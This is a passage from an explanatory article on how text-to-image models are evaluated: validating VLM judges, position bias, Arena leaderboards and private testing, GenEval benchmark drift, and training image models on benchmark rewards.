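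Three of the 18 models also come from Alibaba's Qwen team. The best of them, Qwen Image 2.0 Pro, came fifth, 0.6 points ahead of Seedream 5.0 on Chinese prompts. A high overall correlation can't rule out a small advantage for one company's models. If a judge raised one model by two places and got the rest of the order right, the correlation would still be 0.994. Training the judge on human labels reduces this risk, and comparing its scores with human scores for those three models would measure any advantage.

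### How UltraText Bench checked Q-Judger

*UltraText Bench* uses Q-Judger for a different task, rating dense text. It includes a ten-person human evaluation but doesn't report how often the participants agreed with Q-Judger or with each other, so the evaluation gives no error rate for the judge.

The paper shows that Q-Judger can be both too harsh and too lenient. It gave a Chinese chat screenshot 0 for accuracy and completeness, although related text is plainly visible, and 100 for layout. It gave full marks to the page of code with deformed letters. The examples don't show how common such errors are.

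Q-Judger's correlation of 0.92 with expert reviewers can't be assumed to hold on *UltraText Bench*. In *Qwen-Image-Bench*, it scored each criterion from 0 to 2 and reasoned before answering. In *UltraText Bench*, it gives six ratings from 0 to 100 with reasoning switched off. It is also given the full target text, which could lead a VLM to read misspelled words as correct. A judge needs to be checked again whenever its questions, scale or settings change.

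Correlation is undefined when scores don't vary, so it can't be used to check the images that got 100 on everything. Most of GPT-Image-2's images did, and the only way to check their scores is for people to transcribe the text.

### Automatic win rates and position bias

A VLM can also compare two images. The tester gives it the prompt, both images and a question such as "Which image shows the requested text more accurately?" The judge outputs A, B or tie, and the tester computes the win rate with the same formulas as for human raters.

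Some judges favour the image in a particular position, which is called position bias. To detect it, the tester asks about every pair twice, swapping the order of the images the second time. In this invented example, a judge compares models A and B on 100 prompts.

| Choice when A's image comes first | Choice when B's image comes first | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 44 |
| B | B | 28 |
| A | B | 24 |
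| B | A | 4 |

A wins 68% of comparisons (44 + 24) when its image comes first and 48% (44 + 4) when B's does. A tester who used only one order would have found either a clear win for A or a narrow loss. Averaging the two orders gives 58% and removes the effect of position. Counting the 28 inconsistent verdicts as ties gives the same result, because 44 + 28/2 is 58.

In 24 of the 28 prompts with inconsistent verdicts, the judge chose whichever image came first. An unbiased judge would favor the first image in about half of them, and the probability of it producing a split at least this uneven is less than one in 5,000.

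The two verdicts on a prompt aren't independent, so the tester should average them and treat the prompt as one observation worth 1, 0.5 or 0. Here the standard error is 4.2 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 66%. Treating the 200 verdicts as independent would make the interval too narrow, at 51% to 65%. Swapping the order of the images can't make a weak judge better. A judge that changes its answer on 28% of prompts often can't tell the two images apart.

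Ban and colleagues compared their trained models this way, with Gemini 3 Flash judging each pair in both orders. They then collected 1,899 human votes on six comparisons between their best model and the others. People preferred that model in all six, with win rates of 55.9% to 95.5%. The judge also preferred it in all six. This is encouraging, but because the same model won every time, any judge biased toward its style would also have agreed with people. The judge also gave a single verdict covering text, prompt following and image quality, so the check doesn't test its judgments of text separately.

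### Why text and counting need their own check

A judge's overall accuracy can hide weakness in a single skill. Suppose a checklist has 30 questions per image, three of them about numbers. If a judge gets 75% of the number questions right and 95% of the others, its overall accuracy is 93%, the same as Gemini 3 Flash's.

General-purpose VLMs were poor at spotting malformed letters in the *TextPecker* tests and usually miscounted the dense pictures in *HoloCount*. Neither study had a VLM judge generated images against a prompt, so the results aren't error rates for a judge. But they show that the underlying abilities are weaker than a 93% overall score suggests.

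For text, transcribing what the image says and comparing it with the target string is usually better than asking for a general verdict. For example, the word-matching score GNED almost always agreed with people in Wei and colleagues' small test. A judge is more useful for questions a string comparison can't answer, such as whether a price is beside the right dish.

### Validating a judge

Checking the judge starts with a sample of images that people have rated. The sample should include images from every model under test, with enough from each skill and difficulty level to report results for each separately. Two people rate each image without knowing which model produced it or how the judge rated it, and a third settles disagreements. The raters should answer the same question as the judge, because ratings of overall quality can't validate a judge that decides whether a sign is spelled correctly.

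In each group, the tester then compares how often the judge matches the people's final verdict with how often the two people agreed with each other. The table shows invented results for 100 images per row.

| Skill and difficulty | Two people agree | Judge agrees with final verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Text, up to 30 characters | 97% | 95% |
| Text, over 300 characters | 90% | 71% |
| Counting, 1 to 5 objects | 98% | 94% |
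| Counting, 11 to 20 objects | 84% | 62% |
| All | 92% | 81% |

The judge could replace people for short signs and small counts, where it is almost as reliable as a second person. It fails on long text and larger counts, even though its overall figure of 81% might look acceptable. For 11 to 20 objects, people agree with each other only 84% of the time, so even an ideal judge couldn't be expected to reach 95%.

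Raw agreement can mislead when nearly all images pass. If 95% of signs are spelled correctly, a judge that always answers "correct" agrees with people 95% of the time and never finds an error. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, would be about zero for this judge. The share of wrong images that the judge passes shows the problem more directly.

The last check is whether the judge shares a company or base model with a model under test, as often happens. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Gemini 3 Flash scored the images, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image came first with 0.855, ahead of xAI's Grok Imagine with 0.849. Changing who wrote the questions didn't test for favouritism, because Gemini 3 Flash still answered them. Ban and colleagues could have tested for this by rescoring the images with Qwen3.5-27B, which was nearly as accurate in their own check.

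A judge built on a model from the same company as the image generator doesn't always favour that generator. In the *Imagen 3* test, the Gemini-based VQAScore made two errors on pairs that included Imagen 3, both in Imagen 3's favour. Gecko, which also runs on a Google model, made several errors on such pairs, all against Imagen 3.

The tester can measure favouritism by subtracting the human pass rate from the judge's pass rate for each model. Suppose the judge passes 82% of images from its own company's model and people pass 74%, a gap of eight percentage points. If the gap is only one point for each of two models from other companies, the judge appears to favour its own company's model by seven points.

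With 100 images per model and a judge that disagrees with people on 12% of them, the margin of error on a seven-point difference between models is about eight points, so the difference could be due to chance. With 400 images per model, the margin falls to about four points, and a seven-point advantage would be clear. If the human sample can't be that large, the tester can run a second judge from an unrelated company and treat any ranking on which the two judges disagree as undecided.

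## Reading leaderboards and published scores

Most people who choose an image model rely on a public leaderboard or the score in a company's announcement instead of running their own test. Image companies often quote Arena, a voting website that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and now ranks image models as well as chatbots.

### How Arena ranks image models

On Arena, a visitor types a prompt, and two models draw it. The visitor sees both images without the models' names and picks the better one or declares a tie. Arena then fits scores to all the votes with the Bradley–Terry model. Unlike Google's Imagen 3 raters, visitors choose their own prompts and answer no specific question about the images. Nobody transcribes the text or counts the objects, so a model loses votes for a misspelling only if voters notice it and mind.

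After analysing more than four million prompts, Arena introduced seven categories: product and branding design, 3D imaging, cartoons and fantasy, photorealistic images, art, portraits, and text rendering. A prompt can belong to several. Each category has its own board, which uses the main board's method but counts only votes on prompts in that category. The text-rendering board shows which images people preferred when they had asked for text, not how often the text was correct. One of Arena's example prompts for this category asks for a cartoon character, a wooden crate, a potted plant and a 13-word Spanish quotation. A model could easily win that vote because people liked its character, even if the quotation was missing an accent.

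Arena has no category for counting. A request for six chairs would probably fall under photorealism or product design, where the number of chairs is one of many things a voter might look at.

Arena also uses a language model to remove prompts that can't produce a meaningful comparison, such as requests for a written résumé or a video. This removed about 15% of prompts. When Arena recomputed the leaderboard, strong models' scores rose and weak ones' fell, because random votes pull win rates toward 50%. If model A would win 70% of votes on sensible prompts, but 15% of all votes come from prompts on which people choose at random, A wins 0.85 × 70% + 0.15 × 50%, or 67%. Removing those prompts raises A's win rate to 70% and its Elo lead from 123 points to 147. Scores from before and after such a change aren't comparable, even for a model that hasn't changed.

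### Reading the text-rendering board

The table shows part of Arena's (2026) text-rendering leaderboard of 9 April, which covers 54 models and about 1.15 million votes. The last column gives the range of ranks each model could hold, given the uncertainty in the scores.

| Place | Maker | Score | Votes | Possible places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google | 1292 ± 8 | 11,697 | 1 |
| 2 | Google | 1259 ± 7 | 21,971 | 2 to 4 |
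| 3 | OpenAI | 1256 ± 6 | 25,804 | 2 to 4 |
| 4 | Google | 1254 ± 7 | 24,536 | 2 to 4 |
| 5 | Reve | 1215 ± 11 | 2,625 | 5 |
| 18 | ByteDance | 1144 ± 11 | 3,099 | 11 to 24 |

By the Elo formula, the 33-point gap between the top two models means the first should win about 55% of votes against the second. If the two margins are independent 95% intervals, the margin on the gap is √(8² + 7²), or about 11 points, so the win rate is probably between 53% and 56%, which is a real but small lead. The next three models are effectively tied, and the model in 18th place could be as high as 11th or as low as 24th.

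This ranking went out of date within two weeks. On 21 April, Arena announced that GPT-Image-2 had taken first place on the overall text-to-image board with 1512 points, 242 ahead of Nano Banana 2 with web search. Arena called the gap, which predicts a win rate of 80%, the largest it had seen. The overall board covers prompts of every kind, so GPT-Image-2's lead on text prompts alone could have been larger or smaller. *TextCanvasBench*, which does check the text, also puts GPT-Image-2 first, but only 4.7 points out of 100 ahead of Nano Banana Pro on its text score with English descriptions.

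Rating gains in company announcements can also be converted to win rates. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reports that the model gained 91 points on text rendering over MAI-Image-2.5 and 79 points overall. At those ratings, voters would be expected to prefer the new model on about 63% of text prompts and 61% of all prompts. Most of the gain on text prompts may therefore come from general improvements in the pictures. The announcement gives no spelling accuracy for either model, so the share of correctly spelled signs could have risen a lot or hardly at all.

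By late November, ByteDance's Seedream 5.5 had entered the overall board in 11th place with 1296 points, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese technology news site. That score would have been enough for second place in April. The summary also warns that the votes reflect preference rather than ability, that scores on different boards aren't comparable, and that differences within the margin of error count as ties.

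Scores don't carry over to other voting sites either. On Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, which also uses blind votes, GPT Image 2 led with 1339 points and Nano Banana 2 had 1255. The 84-point gap predicts that GPT Image 2 would win 62% of votes between the two, compared with 80% from Arena's April figures. The dates differ, and Arena's figure was for Nano Banana 2 with web search, so part of the disagreement may be real change.

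### Private testing

In August 2026 an image model called "mona-lisa-1" appeared on Arena. Users found an OpenAI watermark in some of its images and guessed that it was an unreleased OpenAI model, according to the Taiwanese news site ETtoday's *OpenAI神秘模型現身Arena 代號「蒙娜麗莎」疑似GPT Image 2.5新版本* (2026). Companies often test models this way before release, and critics of Arena think the practice distorts the rankings.

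In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Arena's chatbot board from January 2024 to April 2025, using data on two million votes and 243 models. They found that Meta had tested 27 private versions shortly before releasing Llama 4. Companies didn't have to publish the scores of all their versions, so they could release the one that did best. The version on the board also wasn't guaranteed to be the one customers would get. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the same board.

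The effect of picking the best version depends on why the versions differ. On the text-rendering board above, a model with about 3,000 votes has a margin of ±11, which corresponds to a standard error of 5.6 points. Suppose a company submits identical copies of one model, so that only luck separates their scores. On average, the best score then exceeds the model's true score by the following amounts.

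| Copies tested | Standard errors above the true score | Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 9 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 11 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 13 |

In its reply, Arena published a similar estimate of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and pointed out that the effect shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues' simulation gives much larger gains, but their figures are inconsistent, with about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena objected that these numbers depend on a spread the researchers chose arbitrarily.

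Arena has the better argument about the size of the effect from luck alone. But real companies submit different versions, not identical copies. If the true scores of ten versions have a standard deviation of 20 points, the highest-scoring version is about 32 points above the average, and about 30 of those points reflect a real difference in what voters like. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps companies find their best model. The objection is that a company with ten attempts has an advantage over a company with one, and readers can't see how many attempts each had.

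Singh and colleagues also submitted models to Arena. Two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the intervals for the identical copies overlap. Their 17-point difference is well within chance, so a gap of a few places on a leaderboard means little.

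Arena also rejected the claim of favouritism. Any company may test as many versions as Arena has capacity for, and Arena promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Arena's first response didn't address companies choosing which score to publish. The later promise partly addresses this, since new votes remove the luck from the chosen score, but readers still don't learn about the versions that lost.

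Companies can also learn from the votes. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the chatbot board. When they raised the share of Arena data in a small language model's training from none to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as its judge, so the result doesn't measure the effect on real votes. An image company that sees thousands of users' poster requests could similarly learn which styles win, but nobody has measured this for the image board.

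Surge AI, which sells human-rated data and so has a commercial interest, argues that Arena's voters favor answers that look impressive over answers that are correct. Its staff checked 500 chatbot votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Such a high rate may reflect differences in taste as much as mistakes, but the concern is stronger for images, which people tend to judge at a glance.

### How a fixed test wears out

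A fixed prompt set avoids the problems of private testing and popularity, since anyone can run the same prompts and check the results against the same answers. But its scores can become less accurate over time even if the test stays the same. The best-documented example is GenEval, a set of 553 prompts from 2023 that developers have used to evaluate Stable Diffusion 3, Qwen-Image and many other models. It covers single objects, pairs, colours, positions and counts of two to four. An object detector trained on COCO photographs finds the objects, and CLIP identifies their colours.

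Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, had people check the images that eight models generated for all 553 prompts. For six of the models, people also checked images generated from prompts that a language model had rewritten to add detail. Three people judged each image, giving 23,226 judgements in total. The table shows the percentage of images that passed for six of the eight models.

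| Model | GenEval's scorer | People | Scorer, rewritten prompts | People, rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | – | – |
| SDXL | 53.5 | 56.6 | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 82.5 | 92.8 |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 62.9 | 73.1 | 79.6 | 95.3 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 87.2 | 94.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 96.7 |

The scorer's result is within about three points of the human result for the two oldest models, but 17.7 points too low for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift. The scorer's detector was trained on photographs in which, for example, a dining table usually appears from above with chairs or people around it. When the 2025 model Bagel drew a dining table, the detector labelled it a bench, so the image failed. Newer models draw a wider range of scenes, so more of their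 correct images differ from the detector's training photographs.

Drift can reverse a ranking. On the original prompts, the scorer rates Qwen-Image six points above Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, while people rate Gemini slightly higher. Kamath and colleagues note that papers typically report improvements of two or three points on GenEval, far less than the scorer's error on recent models.

Drift also hid that the test was saturated. Human raters passed between 94.8% and 96.7% of the images that each of the four newest models made from rewritten prompts, although a published score of 82 suggests that a model still has room to improve. With 553 images per model, the margin of error is about 1.7 points either way, so the test can't reliably rank these models. The leading models are similarly bunched near the top of LongText-Bench.

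A later check is consistent with this. *EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for making images follow their prompts more closely, used GPT-5.5 to review 227 of its images that GenEval's scorer had failed. GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them (84%) correct. The check relied on another automatic judge. It also covered only failed images, so it couldn't find wrong images that the scorer had passed.

### GenEval 2

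The replacement has 800 prompts that combine more requirements, such as "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows". Kamath and colleagues call each object, attribute, number or relation an atom, so this prompt has seven. The set has 100 prompts at each length from three to ten atoms, and the requested counts range from two to seven. An image passes only if every atom is correct.

By human judgement, Qwen-Image did best with rewritten prompts, getting 85.3% of the atoms right but only 35.8% of the prompts. Most of that difference arises because a prompt passes only if all its atoms are right. If each atom were right 85.3% of the time, independently of the others, a three-atom prompt would pass 62% of the time and a ten-atom prompt 20%, and the average over all eight lengths would be 38%. A low prompt score on GenEval 2 therefore reflects how many atoms each prompt contains, and the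 separate score for counts is a better measure of counting. Counting was one of the three weakest skills of the newest models, along with spatial relations and actions such as one animal chasing another.

The automatic scorer, Soft-TIFA, asks a VLM one question about each atom and records the probability *p* that it gives to the right answer. The score for an image with *N* atoms is the geometric mean:

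score = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_N)^(1/N)

Suppose an image has the right animal and the right colour but the wrong number, and the VLM's probabilities are 0.95, 0.95 and 0.10. The ordinary average is 0.67, while the geometric mean is 0.45, so a single clear failure lowers the score more. Kamath and colleagues tested how often the scorer gives a correct image a higher score than a wrong one. Soft-TIFA did so in 94.5% of pairs, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore using the same VLM.

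This makes Soft-TIFA good at telling right images from wrong ones, but its score isn't a pass rate. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 44.6 on Soft-TIFA, while people passed 31.0% of its images. The score was 13.6 points too high, an error not much smaller than GenEval's 17.7 points in the opposite direction. Soft-TIFA scores are still useful for comparison with each other.

VLM scorers drift too. Kamath and colleagues ran VQAScore with three generations of Alibaba's Qwen VLMs, from August 2024, January 2025 and September 2025. Each one's scores matched people's judgments well for image models older than itself and less well for newer ones. Soft-TIFA drifted less, perhaps because narrow questions are easier to answer about unfamiliar images, but the researchers expect it could drift more over a longer period.

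### Training on the test's own score

A test also loses value when developers train a model to score well on it. In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) openly trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium this way, using GenEval's scorer and OCR software to compute the rewards. The counting reward is 1 minus the error as a share of the requested number, as in relative precision. The text reward is 1 minus the character error rate, with negative results set to 0, and they then used the same formula to measure text accuracy.

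For each prompt, the training method generates a group of images and scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward from the image's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the prompt is "three cats" and four images show 3, 2, 4 and 3 cats. Their rewards are 1, 0.67, 0.67 and 1, with an average of 0.83 and a standard deviation of 0.17. The correct images score +1 and the wrong ones −1, and training makes the model more likely to draw images like the correct ones.

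| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval, overall | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| GenEval, counts of two to four | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Counts of kinds of object left out of training | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Counts of five or six, after training on two to four | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| Text accuracy on short signs | 0.59 | 0.92 |

The model did learn something general, since its accuracy on five or six objects more than tripled, to 0.48. But a reader who saw only its overall GenEval score of 0.95 would expect far better counting. That score was also higher than GPT-4o's 0.84, yet in Zhao and colleagues' hand-counted test, GPT-4o was far better at drawing seven objects than a reward-trained version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

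The text result is based on a narrow set of prompts. Every prompt followed the pattern of a sign that says something, and GPT-4o wrote both the 20,000 training prompts and the 1,000 test prompts. The score therefore measures how well the model draws that kind of sign, as the OCR software reads it.

Training can also damage qualities the reward doesn't measure, which researchers call reward hacking. Liu and colleagues limited this with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Without the penalty, the GenEval score still reached 0.95, but an automatic rating of image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77. With it, the rating was 4.01. The penalty slows training. *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching* (2025), which also trained on GenEval and OCR rewards, left it out of most experiments for that reason.

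Developers now train models to raise these scores. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a successor to Flow-GRPO that reaches 0.97 on GenEval and another method that reaches 0.95 on OCR accuracy. GenEval's scorer wrongly fails many correct images from models that weren't trained on it, so a model that passes 97% of the time has probably also learned to draw objects in ways the scorer's old detector recognises. Anyone reporting a GenEval score should therefore say whether the model was trained on GenEval's scorer.

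### Checks for a published score

A model's name often doesn't identify which version was tested. Willison (2026), in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, notes that OpenAI's September release has two versions for developers, Sunburst and Flare. OpenAI recommends Sunburst for precise editing and Flare for fast everyday images, so a score for "ChatGPT Images 2.5" could describe either. The date the tester made the images matters as much, as *NumBench*'s old OpenAI images show.

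Rewriting prompts changed human scores on GenEval more than most new models do. It raised FLUX.1 [dev]'s score by 22 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image's by less than four. A comparison is fair only if every model had its prompts rewritten or none did, but some commercial services may rewrite them without telling the user.

A model's description should also include its resolution and quality settings. Artificial Analysis lists GPT Image 2 at its "high" quality setting. A February 2026 copy of Arena's overall board in OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* (2026) lists Gemini 3 Pro Image twice, with 1233 ± 5 points for the standard version and 1237 ± 5 for the 2K version. Voters evidently cared little about the extra resolution, but it could matter much more for a page of small print.

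A small gain is more likely to be luck when a test uses fewer images per prompt. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) estimates that, with one image per prompt, the standard error of its main score is 1.3 points for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 2.4 for FLUX.2 [klein]. Averaging four images per prompt halves both. If two versions of FLUX.2 [klein] have independent errors, the difference between them has a 95% margin of 6.7 points with one image per prompt and 3.3 points with four. Single-image tests are still common. *DraCo* (2025), which has a model sketch a draft before the final picture, used one image per prompt on GenEval because its base model was slow. It also matters whether a score averages the images or, like T2ICountBench's, passes a prompt if any one image is right.

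A score can also change without any change in the images. Dropping prompts that a safety filter blocks, as Amazon did for its Nova models, removes the cases in which a user would have received nothing. The rule for ties can move a win rate by 20 points. A score for English text may not indicate how well a model renders Chinese, as with GPT Image 1.5 on *UltraText Bench*. Without a confidence interval, readers can't tell a real lead from chance.

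The last check is who ran the test and who chose to publish the result. A company that tests its own model can pick the prompts, the rival models and the result it announces. The table shows how all the checks apply to Microsoft's 91-point gain on text rendering.

| Check | What the announcement and Arena's method provide |
|---|---|
| Model version and date | MAI-Image-2.6 against MAI-Image-2.5, August 2026 |
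| Prompt rewriting | no information |
| Resolution and quality setting | no information |
| Images per prompt | one from each model per vote |
| Discarded outputs | Arena removes unsuitable prompts, and there is no information on blocked images |
| Tie rule | no information |
| Language | no breakdown |
| Interval | none |
| Who ran the test | Arena collected the votes, and Microsoft chose which gains to announce |

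Arena's own leaderboard would show the confidence interval and the number of votes. Even if the interval is narrow, someone who needs correctly spelled signs would still have to generate some with both versions and check the spelling.
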